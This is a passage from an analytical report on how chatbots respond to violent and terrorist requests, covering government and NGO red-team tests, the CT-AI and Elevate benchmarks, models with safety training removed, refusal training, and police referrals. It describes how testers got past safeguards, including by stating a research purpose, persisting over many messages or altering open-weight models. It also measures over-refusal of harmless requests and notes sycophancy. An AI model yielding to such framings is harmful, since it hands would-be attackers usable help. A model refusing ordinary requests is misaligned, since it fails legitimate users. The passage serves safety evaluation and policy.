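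Newer models are not always safer. When CCDH repeated an earlier test about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, the share of harmful replies rose from 43 percent with GPT-4o to 53 percent with GPT-5, which OpenAI had presented as safer. GPT-5 also invited the user to continue in 99 percent of its replies, compared with 9 percent for GPT-4o. But GPT-5.4 facilitated violence much less often than GPT-4o in the replays of conversations with delusional users, so Google and OpenAI may be right that their chatbots have improved. The researchers wondered whether Claude would still do as well after Anthropic weakened a long-standing safety pledge.

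The most important later test came from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. Its staff posed as ordinary users, Meyer reports in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (2026). In April 2026 they randomly assigned ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to one of two attack scenarios and used well-known techniques to get past the safeguards. Within 12 hours they had obtained information that the GAO judged could help someone plan and carry out an attack, ABC News reports in *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). The information covered targets and weapons and, in some cases, timing and how to avoid police attention. The investigators checked the instructions through research and surveillance and with a bomb squad commander, whereas CCDH assessed whether an answer was usable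 but not whether it was correct.

The GAO tested each chatbot only once and did not reveal which produced which result, so readers cannot use its report to rank them. If all four had the same chance of failing, four failures in four attempts would be compatible with a failure rate as low as about one-half. All four companies told the GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the test.

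The two studies also tested different kinds of attacker. CCDH's pretend teenagers showed warning signs before asking for help, and Claude usually noticed. The GAO's investigators set out to defeat the safeguards, and all four chatbots, including Claude, gave them usable information. A chatbot that is good at detecting warning signs may stop an impulsive teenager who reveals his anger, but it has far fewer signs to detect when an attacker knows what to hide.

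## Benchmarks of terrorist misuse

Investigators usually test a few chatbots at one moment. The GAO's staff tried four, once each. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed scoring rule, so different teams can put the same questions to dozens of models, and later to their successors, and compare the scores. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) re-examined whether models would try to persuade people on harmful subjects such as radicalisation. It found that the companies were moving in opposite directions, which a single round of testing could not have shown. OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer models almost never complied, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had got worse and complied with nearly every request.

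Benchmarks that measure dangerous help from chatbots are harder to publish than benchmarks of skills such as arithmetic. Releasing every question and answer lets outsiders check the scoring, but it also lets attackers read the answers and developers train their models to refuse those exact questions. If the researchers keep the material private, everyone else has to trust their scoring.

### The CT-AI Benchmark

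Tech Against Terrorism launched its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark (CT-AI) at the United Nations on 1 July 2026. The organisation argues that governments' security reviews of new models look mainly for cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear dangers and treat terrorism as a secondary concern. It listed about 150 ways terrorists could misuse AI and tested 26 of them in a self-funded pilot.

The pilot covered 27 models from the United States, China, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. Four were closed models, available only through a service the developer controls. The other 23 were open-weight, and two of those were copies with their safeguards removed, which the researchers included as a worst case.

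Each request came in three versions with the same technical content. One stated a harmful purpose, one stated no particular purpose and one presented the request as research. The models answered each question once, in English, with no follow-up and no second attempt after a refusal. The researchers graded nearly 2,500 replies.

Full refusals made up 57 percent. Hedged compliance, at 15 percent, was the largest of the other categories, so replies that simply helped, without any warning, must have been rarer still. About a third of all replies gave uplift. Since a full refusal gives none, that third must come from the 43 percent of replies that were not full refusals:

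share giving uplift = share not refused × share of those that went beyond a web search

0.33 ≈ 0.43 × 0.77

When a model did not refuse, its reply gave uplift about three times in four. The first number on the right reflects the model's willingness to help, and the second depends largely on what it knows. Hadley reports that 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public sources. Nine gave answers that were also accurate and usable.

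Models refused about a third of requests about edged weapons, firearms and improvised chemical weapons, compared with about 80 percent of requests about explosives. They complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about avoiding detection and about planning with AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves. Hadley thinks developers built their safeguards around the questions they expected. If so, they gave too little attention to knives and guns, which several recent attackers used.

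A refusal rate gives a question about kitchen knives the same weight as one about explosives, although a model can add very little to what anyone already knows about a kitchen knife. Tech Against Terrorism itself warns that a refusal rate is not a safety rating and that the severity of the help matters more.

### When only the stated purpose changes

Compliance rose from 17 to 42 percent when the user claimed to be doing research. The technical content stayed the same, so differences between subjects can't explain the rise.

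The two altered models complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests, so they probably inflate the average rates for both purposes. If the published rates include them and every model answered the same number of questions, the other 25 models complied with about (27 × 17 − 189) ÷ 25, or 11 percent, of requests with a harmful purpose. The same calculation gives about 38 percent for research. On these estimates, stating a research purpose instead of a harmful one more than triples compliance, a larger effect than the published rates show.

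Some difference between the versions is desirable. Historians, police trainers and content moderators all need to ask about terrorism, and a model that ignored purpose would have to either refuse them or help a declared attacker. It seems reasonable for a model to accept a claim of research as grounds for explaining how armed groups have raised money, but not for giving instructions that could be used to kill a crowd. Because the benchmark treats all its requests as harmful, whatever their stated purpose, it can't measure how many real researchers a stricter model would obstruct.

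The lower figure is harder to excuse because these users had said they meant harm. Refusing them would not have hindered any honest researcher, yet ordinary models complied about one time in nine.

### What 2,500 replies can support

The 27 models gave nearly 2,500 replies, or about 92 each. That is roughly one reply per model for each of the 78 combinations of 26 kinds of misuse and three stated purposes. The table gives approximate 95 percent margins of error, assuming that the researchers spread the questions evenly and that the replies were independent.

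| Result | Replies behind it | Rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full refusals, all models | 2,500 | 57% | 2 points |
| Compliance, harmful purpose | 830 | 17% | 3 points |
| Compliance, research purpose | 830 | 42% | 3 points |
| Refusals on explosives | 96 | 80% | 8 points |
| Refusals on acquiring firearms | 96 | 33% | 9 points |
| Refusals by one average model | 92 | 57% | 10 points |

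The 2,500 replies were not independent, because 27 models answered each question and an alarming question will make most of them refuse. If the correlation (ρ) between answers to the same question is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 26 × 0.2 = 6.2, so the replies carry as much information as about 400 independent ones. The margin of error on the overall refusal rate then grows from 2 percentage points to 5, which is still precise enough to conclude that these models often failed to refuse.

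The ranking of models is much less certain. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with the Chinese model MiniMax close behind. The two altered models and two from the French company Mistral came last. If one model refused 70 percent of its 92 questions and another refused 60 percent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 14 points, so the two could easily swap places in a second run. The true margin is probably a little smaller because every model faced the same questions, but models with similar ranks in the middle of the table are still hard to separate.

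Comparisons between subjects are also limited by the small number of questions on each. If the questions are spread evenly, each kind of misuse gets only three or four, which may be the three versions of a single request. The gap between explosives and firearms is far too large to be explained by chance variation in the replies, but it could partly reflect the choice of a mild firearms question. Testing several requests of differing severity on each subject would show whether it does.

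The overall average also counts every model equally. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users and some of the small open-weight models have very few, so an uplift rate of one-third does not mean that a third of real attackers' questions would get useful answers.

### A larger run and a stricter rule

In October the organisation tested more than 130 models on hundreds of requests, some of which opened with a plain statement of terrorist intent. Three in five models failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. A model failed if it gave even one complete and specific answer on a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100.

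Under the first half of that rule, a model is more likely to fail a longer test, even though it is no less safe. If a model gives such an answer once in every 200 dangerous questions, its chance of failing is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, where *n* is the number of dangerous questions. That chance is 37 percent after 92 questions and 78 percent after 300.

A strict rule still makes sense here, because an attacker may need only one answer. But a model is said to "fail" whether it slipped once or helped every time, so readers also need its score. The run also included altered models, all of which failed, according to The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026). The failure rate among unaltered models must therefore have been lower than three in five.

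### The search-engine objection

Sceptics object that a determined person could find the same information online. An analysis published by the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET) supports them, finding no public case in which generative AI appeared to have supplied a technique that would have been hard to get elsewhere, although it discussed only three cases. Such evidence shows what known attackers needed from a chatbot, which may be much less than a model would have given them.

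CT-AI tests the objection by comparing each model reply with public sources. For each request, a program runs the equivalent web searches and gathers what a competent person could find in a comparable time. Researchers then grade how the model's reply differs from that material. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, they must also consider accuracy. CCDH made no such comparison, so the benchmark's one-third is better evidence of uplift than CCDH's 75 percent.

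How much a chatbot adds to ordinary searching depends on how much time the searcher gets. For example, a chatbot might supply nine of the ten facts a plan requires within a minute, while a careful searcher finds seven in an hour and all ten in a day. The chatbot adds two facts compared with an hour of searching, but compared with a day it adds none and only saves time. The hours saved would matter far more to someone who starts asking on the morning of an attack, as the man accused of the Florida State University shooting allegedly did, than to someone who plans for months.

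The uplift from a chatbot also depends on the searcher's skill. A frightened or confused 16-year-old may search badly and believe the first thing he reads, so he could gain more from a chatbot than the benchmark suggests, while a trained soldier could gain less. The program that does the searching could also exaggerate the uplift if it avoids extremist sites or declines to collect some of what it finds, because the web would then look less helpful than it is.

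The comparison covers only what the two sources provide in writing. Someone with correct instructions may still lack the patience or skill to follow them, and in some plots that is probably the main obstacle. Researchers could estimate the real effect better by giving volunteers a harmless task of similar difficulty and comparing how well they do when half use a chatbot and half use a search engine. This experiment would still not measure the effect of a chatbot encouraging someone to carry out a plot.

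An average also does not show how serious the uplift was. Broekaert and Clarke find that AI worsens the worst-case scenarios more than the likelier ones. A third of replies could be mostly small conveniences, or could include a few answers that matter more than the rest combined. The nine models that gave accurate, usable answers about the most destructive weapons are therefore stronger evidence against the sceptics than the overall rate.

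### Models that anyone can alter

People who download an open-weight model can remove its safety training. In the October tests, Meta's original version of a small Llama model scored 97 out of 100, and an altered copy scored about 3, The Express Tribune reports. The original refused requests about attacks, terrorist financing and radicalisation that the copy answered in detail.

Both scores may be accurate, but the 97 describes only the version that Meta published. The company behind a closed model decides which version people use, so a good score is some evidence of how the model will respond to an attacker. An attacker using an open-weight model can choose the version. Falcon3's high place in the July ranking therefore means less protection for third parties than Claude's does, even if the two models refuse equally often.

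Tech Against Terrorism found that whether a model was open or closed did not separate safe models from unsafe ones in the pilot. The comparison was limited because it included only four closed models, and it covered only how models behaved during the test. Open and closed models differ more in what can be done after a fault is found. A company can correct a closed model, but it cannot recall open-weight model files that people have already downloaded, so testing before release matters more for open-weight models.

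The altered models' compliance rates of 89 and 100 percent do not measure uplift. In the calculation above, removing the safeguards pushes the share of requests not refused close to 1, but the usefulness of the answers still depends on the model's capabilities. A small model may answer every request and get much of it wrong. Hadley also accepts that the alteration can worsen a model's general performance. But as developers publish more capable open-weight models, altered copies will tend to give better answers.

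The organisation counted more than 29,000 repositories (collections of files) advertising models without safeguards on Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing AI models. Several repositories may hold copies of the same model, so the count is a poor guide to how many people use these models or why. Apart from one extremist chatbot, the researchers found no evidence of terrorist or extremist groups using the models they tested. This is consistent with attacks so far, in which most of the tools known to have been used were ordinary commercial services.

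Hadley's organisation recommends independent benchmarks, better protection against the removal of safeguards and limits on distributing altered copies. Hadley does not want to ban open models. Hugging Face answered that it regularly moderates content that breaks its rules, and warned that some of the recommendations could undermine open research. Meta said that its models undergo safety evaluations and that its policies prohibit harmful uses. Meta's answer doesn't address the main problem, because neither a policy nor an evaluation of the original model can change what an altered copy does on someone's own computer. Hugging Face's objection is stronger, because researchers who study how safeguards fail may need to share altered models with one another.

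### One question is not a conversation

Tech Against Terrorism calls the pilot's results a conservative floor because a real attacker can rephrase a question or keep pressing. Salmani and Lewis's experiment supports this, as all three of their models gave safe first replies but much worse ones later. A single-question benchmark could therefore give a perfect score to a model that would give unsafe replies by the tenth message.

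The floor applies to the model, however, and an attacker usually uses a finished product. A company may add filters, hidden instructions and monitoring that tests of the model alone leave out. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* reports large differences between the public chat window and the interface that programmers use for automated testing. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit*, which tried to get harmful content from several companies' systems, succeeded with Meta AI in only 5 percent of attempts because a classifier blocked harmful requests before the model could answer. Google's consumer app added essentially no protection. Testers succeeded in 67 percent of attempts on the app, compared with 62 percent on the underlying model.

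In CCDH's test, however, Meta AI helped the pretend attackers in 97 percent of replies. Meta says it changed its chatbot afterwards, which may explain part of the difference. The two tests also covered different subjects, and a filter may work well on openly harmful requests but miss a weapons question that looks innocent by itself.

Longer tests can catch a model that gives way gradually. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026), researchers played users who moved from curiosity and grievance towards extremist beliefs and possible action. They collected 1,800 replies in 180 conversations with ten systems, an average of 18 conversations per system and ten exchanges per conversation. Nomi, a companion chatbot, defended feminism at first but abandoned the defence after ten exchanges, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism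 Loop*. A test that stopped after its first answer would have recorded a success. Arya, the chatbot of the social network Gab, told a user who feared crime by migrants to arm his household. Eighteen conversations per system are too few to rank the systems precisely.

### Elevate

The Christchurch Call Foundation and the non-profit Digital Public Square have built a benchmark around conversations involving violent radicalization. The foundation grew out of commitments governments and technology companies made after a terrorist murdered 51 worshippers at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019. In *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, Windeler and Rice point out that few earlier studies followed long conversations, most looked at deliberate misuse rather than at how a person comes to accept violence, and too few drew on specialists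 who could say whether a simulated user was realistic.

The team first writes scenarios based on research into public online material. Each is an opening message that someone vulnerable to radicalisation might send. The scenarios are checked by a panel that includes people who help others leave violent extremism. An AI then plays the user in a conversation with the chatbot, and judges score the whole conversation against a set of criteria. The team compares human and AI judges but treats the experts' verdicts as the standard. This is a sensible precaution, because automatic labels matched human readers poorly in Moore and colleagues' study of chat logs.

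A simulated user makes the test more realistic but less uniform, because each of the user's messages depends on the chatbot's earlier replies. By the tenth message, two chatbots may be in quite different conversations. *DelusionEval* avoids this by replaying real transcripts, but this makes the conversation less natural.

*Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) reports that the team now calls the benchmark Elevate and has tested 11 chatbots with it. In "exploration" scenarios, the user looks for information, and the chatbot must recognise when to decline to answer or leave something out. In "expression" scenarios, the user airs a grievance, and the chatbot must respond without pushing him further into an ideology. CT-AI would miss failures in expression scenarios, because the user may never ask for anything a model should refuse.

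Even experts disagree about when a sympathetic reply becomes a dangerous one. Mackenzie Rice of the foundation told Jankowicz that a chatbot fails a scenario when most of the judges say it has, because requiring unanimity would ignore this disagreement. The choice of rule can greatly change the results. If three judges each have an independent 40 percent chance of failing the chatbot on a borderline conversation, it fails 6 percent of the time when all three must agree, 35 percent when two are enough, and 78 percent when one is enough.

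## How models are trained to refuse and de-escalate

Unlike experts, who can debate a finished conversation indefinitely, a developer has to decide in advance how its model should answer people who talk about violence, then train it to behave that way in new conversations.

### From a written rule to a reply

Training a model to refuse and de-escalate begins with written rules. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave, and its Usage Policies prohibit customers from, among other things, making threats, developing weapons and trying to get round the safeguards. OpenAI can close the account of a customer who breaks the Usage Policies, but neither document changes what a model writes until the company trains the model to follow it.

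Staff turn the rules into example conversations, often with another model's help. Training then makes the model more likely to produce replies like those in the examples. The examples must include harmless requests as well as harmful ones. If every example that mentions a rifle ends in a refusal, the model will learn to refuse questions about rifles from hunters as well as attackers.

To teach the model which of two passable replies is better, developers have people, or another model working from the written rules, compare replies in pairs. A separate program, the reward model, learns from these choices to give every reply a score. In the usual formula, the chance that a judge prefers reply A to reply B is

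1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two replies have equal scores, a judge should have a 50 percent chance of preferring either one. If a refusal that offers help scores two points more than a curt one, a judge should prefer it about 88 percent of the time. The chatbot then writes many practice replies, and training makes high-scoring kinds more common. Because the chatbot learns whatever the judges reward, people's liking for agreement can also make it sycophantic.

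Next, experts try to make the model misbehave, a practice called red teaming, and some use software to do it. In cybersecurity tests of Claude Fable 5.1, the security firm Gray Swan used an automated attacker on 200 harmful or ambiguous questions. Anthropic reports that the attacker got useful answers to only two. Developers can write new training examples based on the failures.

At release, the developer usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that accompanies every conversation. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that including the company's refusal policy in the system prompt greatly reduced harmful answers. A developer can change the prompt quickly, without retraining the model, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the prompt out.

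These steps give the model tendencies learned from examples, not a list of banned subjects that an engineer could inspect. The tendencies may be stricter or looser than the rule the developer wrote.

### Where the companies draw the line

OpenAI's rule depends mainly on what a reply would enable someone to do. Its models should refuse "instructions, tactics, or planning that could meaningfully enable violence", but may still discuss violence in general terms.

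xAI's published rule for Grok 4 Fast depends more on the user's intent. The model should decline requests that show "clear intent" to do something that threatens severe, imminent harm to others. The company especially emphasizes refusing requests about developing cyber, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It explains that a model has little context and often can't distinguish malice from curiosity.

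This protects curious people, but an attacker can get round it by not stating his intentions. Imminence also seems a poor test for a refusal. OpenAI used a similar test when it decided not to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter, but a mistaken report could have sent police to a harmless person's home. A mistaken refusal harms the user much less, so a company can justify refusing on weaker evidence.

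Anthropic tells Claude to weigh an answer's likely harm against its value, so the same question can get different replies in different conversations. This approach suits ambiguous requests, but it makes the model's behaviour harder to predict than a simple ban would.

Google says Gemini should not encourage real-world violence, but that aim doesn't determine how much Gemini should tell people about weapons. Meta prohibits harmful uses and says it is working on recognising intent behind innocent-looking messages. Character.AI has a different problem because its users come for fiction, and a strict rule against violent language would severely limit what a character such as an anime fighter could say.

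### Three answers to one question

Suppose a user asks which gun would suit a beginner who needs one by the weekend. The user may be a hunter, a woman afraid of a former partner, or an attacker.

A full refusal gives no help to either the attacker, who can still use a search engine, or the frightened woman. Training a model only to refuse or comply also makes a misjudgement more serious. If the model mistakes the attacker for a hunter, he gets everything the hunter would have got.

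OpenAI adopted safe completion for GPT-5, in which the model gives as much help as it safely can and leaves out operational detail. Training focuses on whether the answer is safe rather than on whether the user is good or bad. In this case, the chatbot might explain that a beginner needs lessons and secure storage, and suggest a qualified instructor, which would help the hunter get started but give the attacker little he could use.

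OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3, an earlier model it had trained to refuse. GPT-5 was safer, especially on questions whose answers have both harmless and harmful uses, and much more helpful. Its remaining failures were also less severe, as one would expect, because a model that leaves out the most dangerous details does less damage when it misjudges someone. Leaving out details does less against a knife attack, where there is hardly any technical detail to omit, and it won't stop a model from encouraging violence unless the training also treats encouragement as unsafe.

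The chatbot could also ask what is happening at the weekend and whether anyone is in danger. The hunter would get his answer one message later. The woman could describe the threat, and the chatbot could point her to a domestic violence service or the police. An attacker could give a false, innocent reason, as the killer in Prestatyn did, but some attackers are surprisingly open. The Tumbler Ridge shooter allegedly told ChatGPT that she enjoyed her violent thoughts, and a reply like hers gives the chatbot a clear reason to refuse and discourage the user.

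For this question, asking first and then giving a general answer seems better than refusing or answering in full. If the user had already named people he wanted to kill, the chatbot should refuse outright and try to talk him out of killing them.

### Counting both kinds of error

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 covers 16 areas of the company's usage rules in seven languages. The tests use both harmful requests and requests that touch on sensitive subjects but deserve an answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, considers the model's successor, Fable 5.2, moderately more capable.

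The table shows results for single requests. "Model alone" means the model had no system prompt. The second column in each pair shows results for Anthropic's consumer service, which has a system prompt.

| Model | Safe replies to harmful requests, model alone | Safe replies, consumer service | Harmless requests refused, model alone | Harmless requests refused, consumer service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
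| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

With the system prompt, Fable 5.1's unsafe replies fell from 5.3 to 0.5 percent of harmful requests, while wrongful refusals rose from none to 0.34 percent of harmless ones. Harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones, so even this small rise can affect many people. If a thousand of every million requests on sensitive subjects were harmful, the system prompt would prevent about 50 unsafe replies and cause about 3,400 wrongful refusals, or roughly 70 for each unsafe reply prevented. That may still be worthwhile if the unsafe replies could help someone kill and each refusal delays a user by only a minute.

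Some models are better than others at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Fable 5 did better than Sonnet 5 in every column, so a model can be safer without refusing more harmless requests. In other cases there is a trade-off. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests about computer attacks much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.

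These percentages combine violence with many other subjects. Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5 mainly on illegal drugs and, to a lesser extent, targeted violence. It typically failed by refusing the explicit request and then giving related practical detail, which is close to hedged compliance. Anthropic graded strictly and counted some replies as unsafe even though they discouraged the user. A later model, Claude Opus 5.5, also scored slightly below Opus 5, again mainly because of drugs, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

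OpenAI's December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2 scored responses to extremism and "illicit" requests separately. On extremism, neither the quick Instant version nor the Thinking version, which reasons before answering, gave any unsafe replies. On illicit requests, Instant replied safely 82.7 percent of the time, slightly less often than its predecessor, while Thinking did so 95.3 percent of the time, up from 85.6 percent for its predecessor. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the failure rates are much higher than in ordinary use. The illicit score may be more relevant to many attacks, since people planning violence often ask about a weapon without mentioning an ideology.

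A model that passes all of *n* independent tests could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at 95 percent confidence. For 300 tests, that is 1 percent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise warns, in a section on other kinds of misbehaviour, that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 added two useful kinds of measurement: results at different amounts of reasoning, and simulated deployment to forecast changes in disallowed content. A realistic simulation gives a better idea of how often users will encounter the failures that difficult test questions reveal.

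According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), the open-weight model Beam refused or redirected 88.9 percent of harmful requests and complied with 81.5 percent of harmless ones. It therefore mishandled about one harmful request in nine and failed to comply with nearly one harmless request in five.

Beam's two scores average 85.2 percent. A model that refused every request, or answered every one, would score 100 on one measure and 0 on the other, for an average of 50. Readers need both scores because the average treats the two errors as equally bad, even though helping a murderer is much worse than refusing to help a hunter.

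Reflection AI also reports that Beam had the highest rate of refusing or redirecting harmful requests among open-weight models on the "Pareto frontier", the set of models that no rival beats on one measure without losing on another. If the frontier is based on these two scores, every other model on it must have answered more harmless requests than Beam. Beam and Anthropic's models were tested on different questions, so comparing their rates would not show which company's model is safer.

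System cards also describe a model only at launch. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) repeatedly puts 542 biology questions to models from ten developers. In early November, one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless questions jumped from about 37 to 57 percent. A developer could similarly change how freely a model answers questions about violence after publishing its system card.

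### Keeping a judgement through a conversation

In longer tests, Anthropic's policy experts describe a user with a goal and a set of tactics, and an older Claude model writes that user's messages. The model under test passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout the conversation, which is demanding because a small chance of a mistake in each reply adds up over many replies.

Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1's underlying model did about as well as its predecessor overall but worse on violent extremism, biological weapons, and tracking and surveillance. Help with tracking can endanger third parties because a stalker may need only an address. Reviewers saw the model help before it was clear what the user wanted, and sometimes relax a limit it had already set. It was also slightly more willing to speak as an extremist when the user presented the request as academic or historical. Anthropic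 found that the consumer system prompt and other safeguards reduced these problems.

In 2026, OpenAI made ChatGPT better at spotting subtle warning signs across long conversations, with advice from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in civil liberties and policing. In OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT improved much less on danger to others than on suicide and self-harm.

Training a model to take earlier messages into account requires pairs of long conversations that end with the same message but call for opposite replies. For example, the model should answer a question about a beginner's gun after forty messages about deer hunting, but refuse and try to calm the user if those messages were about a classmate the user hates. The model must also learn when to disregard what a user wrote earlier, so that it doesn't refuse a novelist's question about hunting rifles because she wrote a murder scene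 the week before.

### Refusals that try to help

A bare refusal leaves an angry user as angry as before, and perhaps angrier. In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) tried to build refusals that draw on methods for helping people in crisis. From 16 collections of potentially harmful requests, they chose five areas: suicide and self-harm, sexual crimes, substance use, weapons, and violence. They paired 8,019 requests with suitable refusals, including 1,740 about weapons and 1,377 about violence.

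All the refusals are based on only 14 example responses, written by hand and reviewed by an expert in psychology. Each declines the request, suggests a small step towards calming down or coping, points to outside help and ends supportively. Those about weapons and violence also stress responsibility towards other people.

The team tested this on Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, by putting the method into a long system prompt and, separately, by training a copy of the model on 7,019 of the pairs. A larger Qwen model then judged the replies to 500 new requests, 100 from each area. The last two rows of the table come from XSTest, a separate benchmark with 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous and 200 harmful ones in similar wording.

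| Measure | Ordinary prompt | PsychoSafe prompt | PsychoSafe training, ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused the request | 90.6% | 96.0% | 100.0% |
| Pointed to outside help | 64.8% | 95.2% | 99.8% |
| Psychological grounding, out of 5 | 3.38 | 4.56 | 3.86 |
| Relevance, out of 5 | 3.90 | 4.52 | 3.37 |
| Harmless XSTest requests refused | 12.4% | 24.0% | 4.8% |
| Harmful XSTest requests refused | 63.0% | 78.5% | 15.0% |

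The researchers combined the first four measures into a score out of 100, which rose from 71.9 to 92.0 with the PsychoSafe prompt, an improvement the study reports as 28.1 percent. Part of this gain was almost guaranteed, because the prompt instructed the model to use psychological techniques and suggest outside help, and two of the four measures assessed whether it did. The judge's agreement with two human raters was also only moderate to substantial, at 0.57 and 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

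On XSTest, the prompt led the model to refuse about 31 more harmful requests and 29 more harmless ones, even though it included an instruction to treat educational and research questions as normal. Almost half the requests in the test were harmful. In ordinary use, where a much smaller share are harmful, the model would refuse many more harmless requests for each additional harmful one.

The trained copy had the opposite problem on XSTest, where it refused only 15 percent of the harmful requests. Barmina and colleagues think it probably treated these requests as outside the areas it had learned about. It complied with none of the 403 harmful requests in another benchmark, SORRY-Bench, so a developer that published only that result would have made the model look almost perfectly safe.

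The trained copy also sometimes mistook victims, witnesses and people in emergencies for perpetrators, and urged people who needed practical guidance to reflect on their morals instead. If a woman asks how to protect herself from a man with a gun, a lecture on the consequences of violence could make her stop using the chatbot.

The PsychoSafe prompt tells the model to address suicide and self-harm first when a message involves several dangers, but also to include resources for the others. Someone who plans to kill his family and then himself needs a reply that treats both dangers as urgent. The study did not test whether these refusals calm real users or prevent violence. It used single messages in English, so it can't show what happens when a user rejects the first offer of help and keeps asking.

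### Protections for users under 18

OpenAI reduces access to violent and gory content and to violent role-play for users it knows to be minors. Limiting role-play may remove one of the easier ways to hide a dangerous request. These limits depend on the company knowing the user's age, which a teenager can misstate.

OpenAI introduced parental controls in autumn 2025. A parent can link their account to a teenager's and change the teenager's settings, but can't read the conversations. In rare cases, when software and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parent, sharing only the information needed to help keep the teenager safe.

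That policy suits self-harm better than violence against others. A teenager planning an attack may be calm, and a parent may be one of the people in danger. The Tumbler Ridge shooter, who had identified herself to ChatGPT as a minor, killed her mother. An alert about her distress might have prompted a useful conversation at home, but her mother would not necessarily have learned from it that anyone else was at risk.

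Anthropic limits its consumer service to adults and requires businesses that offer Claude to minors to add safeguards. Its child-safety tests mainly cover sexual abuse and exploitation. Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately in all the long child-safety conversations on the consumer service, but this does not show how it would answer a violent 15-year-old. Character.AI has barred minors from open-ended chat, which protects them from its characters but may lead some to use less restricted services.

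### What unnecessary refusals cost

Hunters usually lose the least when a model refuses, because they can ask a shop or a friend. A writer may lose a scene, although she rarely needs working instructions to make it convincing. In an example Anthropic describes, a user asked for a novel scene with a deceptive phone call about polling stations. The model helped with the scene but left out the caller's script, which would have worked just as well in real life. A model could similarly help a thriller writer describe the fear, noise and aftermath of a shooting without giving usable instructions.

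Researchers and content moderators are harder to satisfy because they sometimes need details that a general answer leaves out. A historian may want to know exactly how a past attack unfolded, and someone who studies extremist recruitment needs to read recruitment material. Developers could give verified professionals wider access, but checking identities takes time and would shut out amateurs and students.

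Developers can also reduce unnecessary refusals once they measure them. Claude Fable 5 used to pass many harmless biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a change to the safeguards cut these transfers by about 85 percent, which helped people asking about symptoms or laboratory results. Before the change, these people still got an answer from the less capable model rather than a refusal.

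Needless refusals can do the most harm to people who fear an attacker, who may be left less able to protect themselves. They may ask how a stalker finds an address, whether a threat sounds serious or what to do if someone fires a gun in a public place, and these questions contain many of the words an attacker might use.

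## Detecting dangerous users and telling the police

If a chatbot refuses to help an attacker, he can still reword the question, try another chatbot or go ahead without one. To stop him, someone has to know about him, and when he uses a commercial chatbot, the first people able to find out usually work for the company that runs it.

### From a flag to a referral

OpenAI described its procedure in April 2026. Classifiers and reasoning models first scan what users write and how they behave. The reasoning models can take more context into account. The company also uses blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known harmful files. Hash-matching works well on known images but can't recognise a newly written threat, so the company relies on classifiers and reasoning models for that harder task.

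Trained reviewers then read the flagged material and the surrounding conversation, and look for patterns in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, decide that the user broke the rules, or pass the case on for closer review. For a serious breach, OpenAI aims to close the account immediately. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. Banned users can appeal.

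Most cases end there. Staff investigate a small number further, using structured criteria to assess the overall risk. Mental health and behavioural experts advise on difficult cases. If staff find an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

An appeal can restore an account but can't undo a referral, because the police already have the user's name and messages. OpenAI also gives no target for how quickly reviewers should reach a flagged conversation. The lack of a target matters a great deal if someone asks about timing on the morning of an attack, though it matters little if a user plans for months.

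### The revised threshold

In 2025, OpenAI's reviewers could report a user who posed an imminent threat to others, according to Gizmodo. Some staff wanted to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter, but company leaders overruled them. The leaders applied a "higher threshold", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026).

Sixteen days after the shooting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister that the criteria had become more flexible. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before reviewers could find a risk of imminent violence. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would now refer the account it had banned in June 2025 to the police.

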